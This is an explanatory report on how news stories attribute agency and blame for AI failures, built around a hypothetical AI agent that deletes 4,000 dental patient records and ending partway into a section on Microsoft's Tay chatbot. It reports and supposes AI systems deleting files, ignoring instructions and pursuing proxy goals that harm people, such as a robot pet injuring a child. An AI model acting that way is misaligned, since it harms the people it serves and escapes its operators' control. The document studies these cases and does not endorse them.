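# How News Coverage Attributes Agency and Blame When AI Systems Fail

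## What does it mean for a news story to assign agency and blame?

When an AI system fails in public, journalists have to explain what happened, and the explanation usually implies who did it and who is at fault. Many of these failures are small. In *Oops?*, their introduction to essays on technical errors, Ananny and Hudson (2025) mention a driverless taxi that circled a parking lot with a dizzy passenger inside, and Apple news alerts about events that never happened. They argue that errors show who has the power to diagnose a breakdown and assign responsibility for it. A researcher studying the news story can ask whom or what the writer presents as having acted (agency) and whom the writer presents as being at fault (blame), and the answers often differ.

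Take an invented case. A software company sells dental practices an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. One Tuesday the manager of a practice types "clean up the old patient files". The agent deletes 4,000 records, some of them belonging to patients with appointments that week. The company had configured the agent to delete files without asking anyone to confirm, and it kept no backup. Three reporters write three leads:

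- Machine-as-actor account: "An AI agent wiped 4,000 patient records from a dental practice's computers on Tuesday, including those of people due for treatment this week."
- User-blame account: "A dental practice lost 4,000 patient records on Tuesday after its manager told an AI agent to 'clean up' old files and did not say which ones she meant."
- Company-blame account: "A software company let its AI agent delete customers' files without asking for confirmation, and on Tuesday that cost a dental practice 4,000 patient records."

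A fact-checker could approve all three leads as written, but they point readers to different remedies. Blaming the agent suggests a better agent, or keeping agents away from medical files. Blaming the manager suggests training. Blaming the company suggests a confirmation step and a backup, and perhaps a law that requires them. The practice might reasonably want all of these, but a lead has room for about one.

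Real disputes are similar. In *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, a study of Austrian news, Brantner and Saurwein (2021) note that companies responding to a failure often blame the technology, while some people point to the users' own responsibility and others hold companies and politicians responsible.

### News frames

Media scholars call this kind of selection framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) provides the definition that researchers later applied to AI stories. Entman wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. In his account, frames can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. One sentence can do several of these, and a frame need not do all four. The company-blame lead defines the problem as an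 unsafe product and diagnoses the cause as a missing safeguard. The word "let" conveys its moral judgement. The lead doesn't state a remedy, but most readers could easily infer one.

Entman gave as much weight to what a story omits as to what it includes. He illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The safe option was chosen by 72 percent when the researchers said it would save 200 people, but by only 22 percent when they said 400 people would die under it. The dental leads differ more than these descriptions do, because the three reporters chose different facts, while Kahneman and Tversky worded the same facts in two ways. Someone who reads only the user-blame lead never learns that the agent could delete files without asking, and so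 cannot take that into account.

This can happen even when reporters are unbiased. Entman held that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still give readers one dominant frame, because a few scattered facts on the other side, such as a company statement in the ninth paragraph, do not add up to a rival interpretation. But he also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, since readers bring their own stored ideas to what they read. Resolve Philly (2022), a Philadelphia journalism organisation, has turned much the same functions into a checklist for newsrooms. Editors can use it to check whether a story obscures who is accountable by leaving out the cause, which is a fair criticism of the machine-as-actor lead. They can also check whether a story hides systemic causes behind personal responsibility, as the user-blame lead arguably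 does.

Researchers need fixed questions to count frames across thousands of stories. In *Framing European Politics* (2000), Semetko and Valkenburg wrote twenty yes-or-no questions, which four coders applied to Dutch newspaper and television stories from the weeks around a 1997 European summit in Amsterdam. One of their five frames was "attribution of responsibility", in which a story presents a problem in a way that attributes responsibility for its cause or solution to the government, an individual or a group. This was the most common frame, with an average score of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the conflict frame.

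The scale behind that result is narrower than the definition. Three of its four questions ask whether the story suggests that government can ease the problem, that government is responsible for it, or that a solution exists. The fourth asks whether an individual or group is responsible, and Semetko and Valkenburg scored it in reverse, so a "yes" lowers the total. A high score therefore means the story presents government as responsible. Applied strictly to the dental case, the scale would give the machine-as-actor lead, which blames no person, a higher responsibility score than the lead that blames the manager. Anyone who uses this frame to study AI failures needs to rewrite the questions first.

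*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) borrowed the definition to study coverage of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted hate speech within a day of its launch in 2016. The paper widened the definition to cover any institution, individual or group. It also treated a frame, which implies a primary agent, as only a premise for attributing responsibility, which means naming the primary agent outright.

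The political scientist Shanto Iyengar had argued that "episodic" television news, which covers single events without their context, leads viewers to blame individuals for social problems. In the Dutch study, Semetko and Valkenburg found that 92 percent of television stories were episodic, yet the serious programmes still held government responsible. They took this as evidence against generalising Iyengar's claim beyond the United States. But his claim was about what viewers conclude, and they measured what the stories contained, so the finding is weaker evidence against it than they suggest. It does show that a reporter covering a single event can look beyond the individuals involved when assigning responsibility, which matters for AI failures because they nearly always reach the public as single events.

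### Four meanings of "responsible"

A headline that reads "AI firm responsible for lost records" could mean at least four things.

It could mean that the firm caused the loss, which is causal responsibility. In the dental case, the manager's instruction, the company's configuration and the agent's deletion were all causes, because the records would have survived if any one of them had been missing. Causation alone is therefore not enough to choose between the three leads.

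It could mean that the firm deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: the person had some causal influence over the outcome, could have known and considered the consequences, and chose freely. The manager had causal influence and chose freely, but whether she could have known the consequences depends on what the company told her. If she saw nothing on her screen to indicate that the agent could permanently erase files, blaming her seems unfair. The company's engineers did know, since they chose the setting. As for the agent, most philosophers hold that present computers are not the kind of moral agents that can be held morally responsible.

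The headline could also mean that the firm is accountable, or has to answer for what happened. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, takes her definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under that definition, an actor owes a forum an explanation of its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The dental company owes its customer an explanation even if every engineer took reasonable care. The forum might be the customer, a regulator or the public, and a newspaper can ask questions on the public's behalf.

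Or it could mean that the firm must pay. Liability is a matter of law and can be separate from everything above. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm even without being at fault. A licence agreement, however, may disclaim any duty to compensate for lost data, so that a company plainly to blame owes nothing. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum criticised software makers for claiming ownership of their programs while disclaiming accountability for how well they worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she contrasted the search for liability, which can end for everyone else once someone is found to compensate the victim, with accountability, which applies to all who were involved.

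### How grammar places agency

Nearly every English sentence needs a subject, and when a writer describes an accident, it is hard to choose one neutrally. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), an experimental paper from the University of South Carolina, gives the example of a medical scanning program. A writer can say that doctors save lives by using the program, or that the program saves lives by enabling doctors to find cancer early. Both sentences describe the same event, but the credit goes to whichever is the subject. Linguists have long held that the subject of an active, transitive verb (a verb with an object, like "deleted the records") suggests will, awareness and causation. They call putting an inanimate thing in that position grammatical metaphor.

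Technology companies do this in their own publicity. One of the paper's examples is Google's statement that its model "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". A company that markets its product this way has little reason to complain when a reporter makes the product the subject of "destroyed". The machine-as-actor lead is a grammatical metaphor of this type. It is not false, because the agent did issue the delete command, but it has no human subject. "The company's agent" would restore one with two more words.

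A writer can also leave out the actor, as in the passive sentence "Four thousand records were deleted." Other passives name the actor but make it less prominent. In the South Carolina experiment, which concerned a fictional medical chatbot, the version meant to play down the machine's agency stated that a dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Leaving out the actor is sometimes honest, as when investigators do not yet know who deleted the files, but then a reporter can say so.

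Some verbs let a writer leave out the actor without using the passive voice. In *How much for a transitive?*, Stanford psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky compared agentive descriptions of accidents, in which a person does something to an object, with non-agentive ones. In an example from their later work, a woman reaching for a napkin either "toppled the candle" or reached for the napkin as "the candle toppled". The equivalent non-agentive wording in the dental case is "the records vanished".

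Verbs of change work similarly. The phrases "became racist" and "turned hostile" describe a change in a chatbot without identifying who or what caused it. They hide the cause only when the surrounding text doesn't give it. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues, who fault the press for misleading accounts of Tay, themselves write that its messages "became" racist and misogynistic, but their previous sentence mentions that hundreds of users had been sending it such comments.

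Mental verbs go further because they suggest a motive. The South Carolina vignettes show how small the edits can be. In the version that presents the chatbot as an agent, it "tried to provide" accurate advice based on what it "knew" about users. The other version describes a system designed to provide advice, based on the company's data. In the case of the deleted records, "the agent decided to delete them" is ambiguous because programmers use "decide" for any program that selects between options, while a general reader may hear deliberation. "The agent panicked" is much harder to defend because it attributes an emotion to software and offers that emotion as the explanation, leaving out the configuration.

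Verbs that humanise AI may be rarer in news stories than critics of AI coverage assume. News From The States reported that Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, of Iowa State University, studied news writing about AI and found that writers did not typically describe it in human terms. Even writers who used a verb like "learns" were not always describing AI as a person when the verb was read in context. A simple count of such verbs will therefore overstate how often journalists humanise AI.

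Nouns can hide an actor too. "Glitch" and "malfunction" let a writer name an event without saying who or what caused it. Ananny and Hudson cite the false evacuation alerts sent to phones in Los Angeles during the fires of January 2025, which the *New York Times* attributed to "an unknown technical glitch." Officials had not yet identified the cause, which might equally have been a bad procedure or a person's mistake, but "glitch" suggests something small and mechanical. Writing "officials do not know why the system sent the alerts" would assume less about the cause.

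### Why AI makes attribution hard

People have a rough rule for dividing responsibility for an ordinary machine between its user and its maker. Matthias gives the example of a candle in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A man who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. The operating manual, written or implied, sets the boundary because it gives the user control of the device by describing what it will do.

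Matthias argued that machines which learn break this rule. Programmers used to write a machine's behaviour line by line, so anyone could in principle find the faulty line and the person who wrote it. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts many connection strengths, which nobody can read as a list of rules, so people can only run test cases and observe the output. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error after installation, so errors are part of how they work. His example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, with costly results. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, and neither could the building's operator.

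The argument is that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. Nobody has that control over a growing class of machine actions, so nobody can fairly be held responsible for them. Since society will not give up such machines, it faces a "responsibility gap".

There are two main ways to resist this. One is to deny that responsibility always requires control. Johnson cites critics who point to strict liability, and others who hold that answering for dangerous products is part of being an engineer, whether or not the engineer could control them. The other, Johnson's own, is to focus on the decisions people make beforehand. A machine that no one can predict exists only if people decide to create, release and accept it, and accepting that no one will answer for it is a separate decision. She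 concludes that if a responsibility gap ever opens, it will be because of human choices, not the complexity of the technology.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a comparison from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. In the dental case, no one at the company chose to delete those 4,000 records, and perhaps no one could have foreseen it. But someone chose to ship an agent that could delete files without confirmation, and someone chose to keep no backup. These were ordinary decisions, and the people who made them could have chosen differently.

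Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of their dangers. He treats this as a separate matter, but it is most of what concerns a reporter, who can ask about design, testing and release. The responsibility gap then remains only for a careful company that tested thoroughly, warned clearly, kept backups and was still surprised. Matthias observes that society already handles some faultless accidents by holding no one responsible and sharing the cost, through insurance for example. That seems a reasonable description of these remaining cases, but it does not fit the dental company.

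The reply also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the parties involved. One firm may have trained the underlying model, another built the agent on top of it, and a practice bought it on a consultant's advice. When many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to establish who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. A reporter on deadline may blame the person who was working most directly with the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator who absorbs blame in this way a moral crumple zone.

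A few philosophers would defend something close to the machine-as-actor account. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that artificial agents can be sources of moral action and can be "accountable" without being responsible, much as a dog can. We can correct the dog, and we can modify or delete the program. This view is attractive because no one has to look for a human culprit who may not exist. Johnson objects that treating the program as an independent agent separates it from the people who designed and deployed it. The view also does not tell us who should make amends, and deleting the program would not restore the dental records.

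### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

Reporters also have to say what kind of failure occurred, and people often use three terms loosely.

A system malfunctions when it does not do what its makers built it to do. The standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. "Malfunction" accurately describes what the machine did, but it does not adequately explain why patients died. The causes included software errors as well as poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

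Misuse means that a person uses a system for a harmful or forbidden purpose, even if the system works perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether phone makers should have anticipated that people would use their products in roadside bombs, so calling something misuse still leaves the maker's part in it open to question.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers or users did not intend. It can happen without a malfunction or malice. Matthias described a case before the term was common, in which a robot pet that can adjust its own walking style learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a child. Galloping did well on the robot's measure of success, which didn't include the child's safety. Since this explanation doesn't involve anger or rebellion, a writer can report misalignment without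 using verbs that attribute a mind to the system.

The deletion of the records could be a malfunction, misuse or misalignment, depending on facts that none of the leads contains. If a coding error made the agent misread the dates on the files, it was a malfunction. If a departing employee had typed the instruction in order to hurt the practice, it would have been misuse. If the agent had learned in training to finish tasks quickly, and deletion was the quickest way to tidy the folder, it was misalignment. The manager's vague request fits none of these definitions by itself. She wanted something legitimate but worded it badly, so a reporter who calls her request misuse wrongly implies that she did something forbidden.

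Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose developers train a program to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stand in snow. The program may learn to detect snow, and then label a wolf in a city street a husky. An engineer might call that a malfunction, because the program gives wrong answers, or a small misalignment, because it learned something other than what its makers wanted. Either way, the cause is the choice of pictures. To find the corresponding cause in the dental case, a reporter would need the exact instruction, the log of what the agent did and the settings under which it ran. On the first day, the company may be the only one with all three.

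## Whom do large samples of AI coverage hold responsible?

A reporter covering the dental case could defend any of the three leads. To learn which kind journalists tend to write, researchers code a sample of texts by fixed rules and count the results, a method called content analysis. Most large content analyses of AI news measure tone or topic. Brantner and Saurwein's Austrian study has the fullest count of who holds whom responsible, but it stops in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared.

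### Responsibility claims in Austrian news

They searched newspapers, magazines and broadcast transcripts from 1991 to 2018 for the German words for robots, algorithms, automation and artificial intelligence, and found 45,034 articles. From a random sample of 1,500 they kept the 1,176 in which one of these was a main or secondary topic. Of those, 56.6 percent were about robots and only 15.1 percent (177 articles) were about AI, so the results describe news about automation in general.

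Coders recorded a responsibility claim whenever someone in an article, including its author, held a person or organisation responsible for a problem or its solution, or called on them to prevent future damage. They found 296 claims across 161 articles, which made up 13.7 percent of the sample. Far more articles, 462, mentioned at least one risk, such as job losses or faulty machines, but 68.2 percent of those contained no responsibility claim.

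The share of articles with a responsibility claim changed somewhat over time. It was at least 19 percent in each year from 2016 and reached one in four in 2018. Claims appeared in 35.1 percent of articles about algorithms, 18.1 percent of those about AI and 7.1 percent of those about robots. The AI figure amounts to about 32 articles over 28 years, which is too few to work out whom journalists blamed for AI in particular.

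The claims were most often addressed to industry (44.6 percent). The last column of this table excludes claims by industry's own representatives.

| Addressee | All 296 claims | The 200 claims from speakers outside industry |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 44.6% | 33.0% |
| Politics | 23.3% | 27.0% |
| Society and civil society groups | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Science and education | 7.4% | 10.5% |
| Individuals | 6.8% | 6.5% |
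| Journalists and media | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Courts and legal bodies | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Half of the 132 claims addressed to industry came from industry itself. In 37 of them the speakers accepted responsibility, and in the other 29 they pointed to someone else in business. An executive's promise to make the company's robots safer counts the same as a critic's accusation that the company sells dangerous ones. Excluding industry's own claims shrinks its lead over politics from 21 percentage points to 6. Journalists made only 27 of the 132 claims, so the 44.6 percent is not the rate at which Austrian journalists blamed companies.

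The count also mixes blame for harm with the duty to prevent it. In one claim addressed to society, a history professor wanted people to think about how humans could live ethically with robots and AI. Another speaker urged journalists to teach readers how social media algorithms work, and neither speaker blamed anyone. Politicians also appeared mainly as legislators, which suggests that many of the claims addressed to them were calls for new laws. Some claims did assign fault. For example, one article reported the technologist Jaron Lanier's view that individual users were responsible for letting internet companies' algorithms turn them into products. But Brantner and Saurwein do not give separate totals for the two kinds of claim, so readers cannot tell from their figures how many claims assigned blame.

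### A scheme with no place for the machine

All seven categories of addressee consist of people and organisations, so a coder could not record an algorithm as the culprit, even if a journalist wrote that it had discriminated against job applicants and mentioned nobody else. The coder could still record a risk. The most common of the 21 risks on the list was "shortcomings of the technology", which appeared in 35.1 percent of the articles that mentioned any risk. Stories that blamed only the technology may well have been coded under that risk, with no responsibility claim. An unknown part of the 68.2 percent could therefore be stories that blamed the technology.

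In the dental case, the lead about the agent that "wiped" the records would be coded as a risk for which nobody is responsible. The other two leads might be coded identically, because a dental practice and a software company are both businesses and would probably both fall under industry, unless the coder decided that the manager was acting as a private individual. That coding would lose the distinction between the firm that builds a system and the firm that uses it, which is often central to disputes about AI agents.

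Journalists can blame a machine whether or not it deserves blame, so there is less reason to leave the machine out of a study of what they write than out of a study of who can be responsible. Leaving it out is defensible in the second kind of study, since most philosophers would say that present computers can't be responsible.

### Who gets to speak

Whom a story holds responsible depends partly on whom the reporter quotes. Media scholars use "standing" to mean having a voice in the news, rather than being discussed by others. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) measured standing in eight newspapers from November 2020 to November 2022. The sample included one quality paper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eleven coders looked for interpretations of AI in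 2,594 articles, found them in 1,588, and noted who voiced each one.

Journalists voiced 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business people 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. Excluding journalists, business accounts for about 36 percent of the rest and scientists for about 31 percent. The Austrian responsibility claims look similar when journalists are excluded, with 41 percent from industry and 39 percent from science. Earlier research on British and American news found that industry dominated, but these two studies suggest that scientists are nearly as prominent and that ordinary citizens hardly speak.

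Business people and politicians were the most enthusiastic speakers in the four-country sample, while interest groups, citizens and non-scientific experts were the most critical. The Austrian figures show no sign that quoting so many companies shifts blame onto users. Industry speakers addressed 7 of their 96 claims to individuals, and scientists addressed 6 of their 91. The two groups differed more on collective responsibility, with scientists addressing over half of their claims to politics or society, compared with about a fifth for industry. These numbers are small and come from general coverage. A company whose product has just failed in public has stronger reasons to blame its users than one discussing automation in an interview.

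Zai and colleagues included a "public accountability" frame, but it is only loosely related to blame. It covers regulation, governance and responsibility, as well as public tasks such as teaching digital skills. An article calling for media literacy lessons and one demanding that a company answer for a faulty product could both fall under it.

They also repeated the analysis with software that picked out named people and organisations that were grammatical subjects. By this method politicians had the highest standing, with 32.8 percent, and journalists fell to 14.6 percent, because the subject of a sentence need not be speaking. "The minister visited an AI laboratory" gives the minister a place in the story but no opinion about AI. A program that measures agency by counting how often "the AI" is a subject will likewise collect many sentences that do not present it as having done anything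 of consequence.

### Counting sentences that treat AI as a person

No large study has counted how often journalists blame the machine, so the nearest evidence comes from counts of anthropomorphic language. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The articles were published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and contain 49,120 sentences that mention AI.

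Their method relies on frame semantics, a theory of word meaning. In this theory, a "frame" is a type of situation with a set of roles, called up by particular words, and is narrower than a news frame. The word "warning" calls up a frame with roles for a speaker and a topic. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the artists fill the speaker role. The word "decided" calls up a frame with a role for the thinker who makes the decision. A program trained on a dictionary of such frames labelled every sentence, and the researchers picked out the sentences in which AI filled a role that normally belongs to a thinking or speaking being.

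The share of sentences that humanised AI fell from 3.22 percent to 2.33 percent after the release of ChatGPT. Their number rose from 190 to 1,011 because the sites published over six times as many articles about AI, so an ordinary reader met them far more often. Both percentages are low, which fits the Iowa State finding that news writers seldom describe AI in human terms.

The fall may simply reflect a headline cliché going out of fashion. In the summer of 2022, image generators were new, and editors liked headlines such as "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50". These made up more than a fifth of the humanising sentences from before ChatGPT, but well under a tenth of a sample of 200 from afterwards. Conversational phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became more common. They attribute speech to a program that does produce text, and hardly anyone would read them as a judgement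 of fault.

For the study of blame, the list of roles matters more than the trend. The list covers thinking and communicating but not plain action, so "the agent decided to delete the records" counts and "the agent deleted the records" doesn't, although either could serve as a machine-as-actor lead. The data contain a closer match, a frame for intentional acts that includes a role for the actor. AI filled that role 45 times in the first half of the year and 340 times in the second. These were 1.1 and 1.2 percent of all the roles AI filled, a difference that could easily be chance. On this evidence, reporters did not become more inclined to present AI as acting on purpose when chatbots arrived. The method also skips sentences that refer to AI only by a pronoun, such as "It then deleted the backup."

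People also disagree about what counts as humanising. Two annotators agreed on 65 percent of the selected sentences from before the release and 59.5 percent of those from after it. The one trained in computer science tended to see technical terms where the social scientist saw anthropomorphism. In Austria, where coders only had to find explicit claims about people and organisations, agreement was at least 93 percent on every variable.

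### How AnthroScore works

Another approach dispenses with lists of roles or verbs. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, start from the fact that English speakers use "he" or "she" for people and "it" for things. They delete the name of the machine from a sentence and ask a language model, trained to guess missing words, which pronoun would fit the gap. If the model expects "she", the rest of the sentence reads as though it were about a person. The score is

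$$A(s) = \ln \frac{P_{\text{human}}(s)}{P_{\text{non-human}}(s)}$$

where the top of the fraction is the total probability the model gives to "he", "she", "him" and "her" in sentence *s*, and the bottom is the total for "it" and "its".

In shortened form, the first dental lead reads "An AI agent wiped 4,000 patient records from a dental practice's computers." With the machine removed, it begins "____ wiped 4,000 patient records". If the model gave "he" a probability of 0.20, "she" 0.10, "it" 0.06 and the other pronouns zero (all invented numbers), the score would be ln(0.30 / 0.06) = ln 5, or about 1.6. A human pronoun would then be five times as likely as a non-human one. A score of zero would mean that the two were equally likely.

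If the human pronouns total 0.03 and the non-human ones 0.60 in "A software company let ____ delete customers' files," the score is ln(0.05), or about −3.0. The method scores a whole text by averaging its sentences' scores. An article consisting of these two sentences would score about −0.7, so a human pronoun would be about half as likely as a non-human one.

In this example, the lead that blames the company scores lower than the one that features the machine. But the score measures how closely a sentence resembles sentences about people, not whom it blames, so a lead that blames the company might also score high. An example is "The AI agent, which the company had recklessly left unsupervised, wiped 4,000 records."

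Cheng and colleagues checked the measure against human judgement by having two of their team annotate 400 sentences. On the 300 drawn at random, the two at first agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.87 after they discussed their differences and annotated again. Sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. But the average in the random set was −3.28, which makes "it" about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she". A sentence can therefore score above average even when "it" is still the more likely pronoun.

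They then compared about 600,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers with 13,719 news headlines and opening lines from articles that cited such papers. The headlines scored higher for anthropomorphism than the abstracts in each of the ten largest research fields, and also when compared with only the abstracts of the papers that the journalists had cited. The verbs most typical of high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool". The abstracts became more anthropomorphic over 15 years, while the headlines showed no significant rise.

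This is good evidence that headline writers humanise technology more than researchers do, but it doesn't show that the habit started with them. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied a simplified version of the score and found at least one anthropomorphic sentence in 34 percent of research abstracts in January 2023 and 40 percent in December 2024. Ryazanov and colleagues think that reporters get much of this language from research papers and company press releases.

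The method can give high scores to sentences that deny AI is humanlike. One high-scoring news sentence that Cheng and colleagues print begins "Large language models don't actually think". Its writer was correcting an anthropomorphic idea, but the model responded to the human verb. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) addresses this by instructing a language model to ignore negated claims when it looks for anthropomorphic phrases. The instructions also separate two things that older methods combine. The first is a verb that people associate with humans, as in "the AI thinks". The second is AI as an agent that independently performs a meaningful action, so "AI creates content" counts but "AI is used to create content" does not. Researchers could use the second category to count leads like "An AI agent wiped 4,000 patient records", but they would need further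 codes to find out whether the same story also blamed the manager or the company.

### Tone, morals and types of risk

After ChatGPT's release, AI news mentioned danger more often and more often presented AI as its source. In the sample that Ryazanov and colleagues collected, the share of articles with at least one word from a danger-related frame, such as "risk" or "warn", rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Their two annotators also read 400 of the sentences containing such words. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35 percent of the sentences from before the release and 64 percent of those from after it. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent.

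A sentence can describe AI as a danger without blaming it, though. The annotators put crime and cheating with AI into this category along with threats to human survival. A sentence about fraudsters using a chatbot to write convincing emails therefore counted as one in which AI was the danger, although many readers would blame the fraudsters. A writer who mentions "the risks of AI" without further detail does not blame anyone. Such vague or unspecified dangers were the largest group in both periods, and their share roughly doubled.

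Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, come closer to measuring judgement, because they study the lesson each story conveys. They collected 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 others for comparison, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to state the moral of each article in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. "Greed", "exploitation", "risk" and "skepticism" were typical of North American stories about AI, while "collaboration" and "progress" were more typical elsewhere.

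The keywords "greed" and "exploitation" suggest human or corporate culprits, but the study did not record who they were. Its keywords also include "accountability" and "responsibility", which it counts as signs of caution, like "privacy" and "safety". An article whose moral is that users must take responsibility for checking a chatbot's answers could receive the same keyword as one whose moral is that companies must take responsibility for those answers.

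The study does establish that North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to have a cautionary moral. Piper and Pearman attribute much of this gap to the region's press being negative about most things. The gap shrank to 5 points after they adjusted for how negative each article was. North American articles in the comparison set were also more negative than those from elsewhere, which supports their view. However, that comparison is weakened by their published sentiment prompts, which ask how a story presents AI, an odd question to ask about articles on other subjects.

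Misuse and malfunction imply different culprits, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counts them separately. The study covers 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa that reported harmful effects of AI. A language model summarised each effect and sorted it into one of seven risk categories. In all six countries, more articles were about malicious actors and misuse than about system safety, failures and limitations. In the United States, the shares were 31.1 and 20.0 percent, and an article could count towards both.

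The misuse category covers very different wrongdoers, so it is not clear evidence that journalists blame users more than machines or their makers. American right-wing outlets, which covered misuse more than any other group did (43.1 percent of their articles), wrote about the government using AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-wing outlets wrote about people using it to spread extremist content. Some right-wing stories complained that AI models themselves favoured left-leaning news sources, which is as much an accusation against developers as against users. The failure category is just as mixed, and includes left-wing stories about chatbots with weak safeguards and right-wing stories about the possible extinction of humanity.

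Another problem is that the model sorted its own one-sentence summaries of each harm, not the journalists' sentences. This is efficient for studying topics, and in a check of 50 articles the summaries captured the reported harms in 48. But the summaries don't preserve the journalists' grammar, so "the chatbot lied" and "the company released a chatbot that gives false answers" might be summarized the same way.

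A smaller, interpretive study suggests how the press can criticize AI while placing little blame on decision-makers. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics often allege, and much reporting on power struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens. They also found a recurring assumption that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course uncertain. Magalhães argues that this assumption served the interests of large technology companies.

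His argument concerns responsibility, though the study did not count how often stories assigned it. Johnson responded to the responsibility gap by arguing that people decide to create, release and accept a machine. A reporter who treats the spread of AI as inevitable has little reason to ask about those decisions. This may not affect stories about particular failures, since a reporter can believe that AI is unstoppable and still ask why a company kept no backup.

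### Few failures in the samples

Most of these researchers gathered articles by searching for general terms such as "artificial intelligence", while Cheng and colleagues took headlines from news articles that cited research papers. The samples therefore mix product launches, business news, opinion and research, and incidents like the dental one are rare. In the 200 danger-related sentences that Ryazanov and colleagues examined from after the release of ChatGPT, one annotator found 11 about specific reported cases and the other found 7. In the 200 from before the release, the counts were 6 and 0. Since so few sentences describe actual events even when they are chosen for mentioning danger, the overall figures for AI coverage provide very little evidence about how journalists explain a failure.

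The samples also predate the stories of 2025 and 2026 about AI agents that deleted files or ignored instructions, since the most recent sample ends in October 2024. Agents act on their own, so reporters have more opportunities to make them the subject of a verb like "wiped" than they do with image generators. The low rates of humanising language from 2022 and 2023 may not hold for these stories.

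A better study would start with failures. For each article, coders would record whether the writer presents the machine, the user, the deployer and the developer as causing the harm, and separately whether the writer blames each of them. Coders could choose several answers, because a reporter can write that an agent deleted the files, that a manager's instruction was vague and that the company should have required confirmation. They would also record whether an accusation comes from the reporter or from someone quoted, which the Austrian study did and the language-based studies did not. The content analysis of Tay did some of this, but for only one incident.

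The articles needed for a larger study have already been collected. Allaham and colleagues downloaded 2,724 articles about 529 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that draws heavily on news reports, but used them only to find more search terms.

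## How did the press explain the failure of Microsoft's Tay in 2016?

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, on March 23, 2016, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. It is one of the few AI failures for which researchers have counted whom the press held responsible. Enough of the tweets survive in screenshots and news reports to compare the coverage with what happened.

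### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay imitated the style of an American woman of about 19. In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) trace Tay to XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot popular in China, and report that Tay's training material included the banter of improvisational comedians. Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within hours, people were sending it racist and misogynistic messages. Its tweets were soon praising Hitler, denying the Holocaust and insulting Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online harassment. The account held more than 96,000 tweets when a reporter searched it for The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours.

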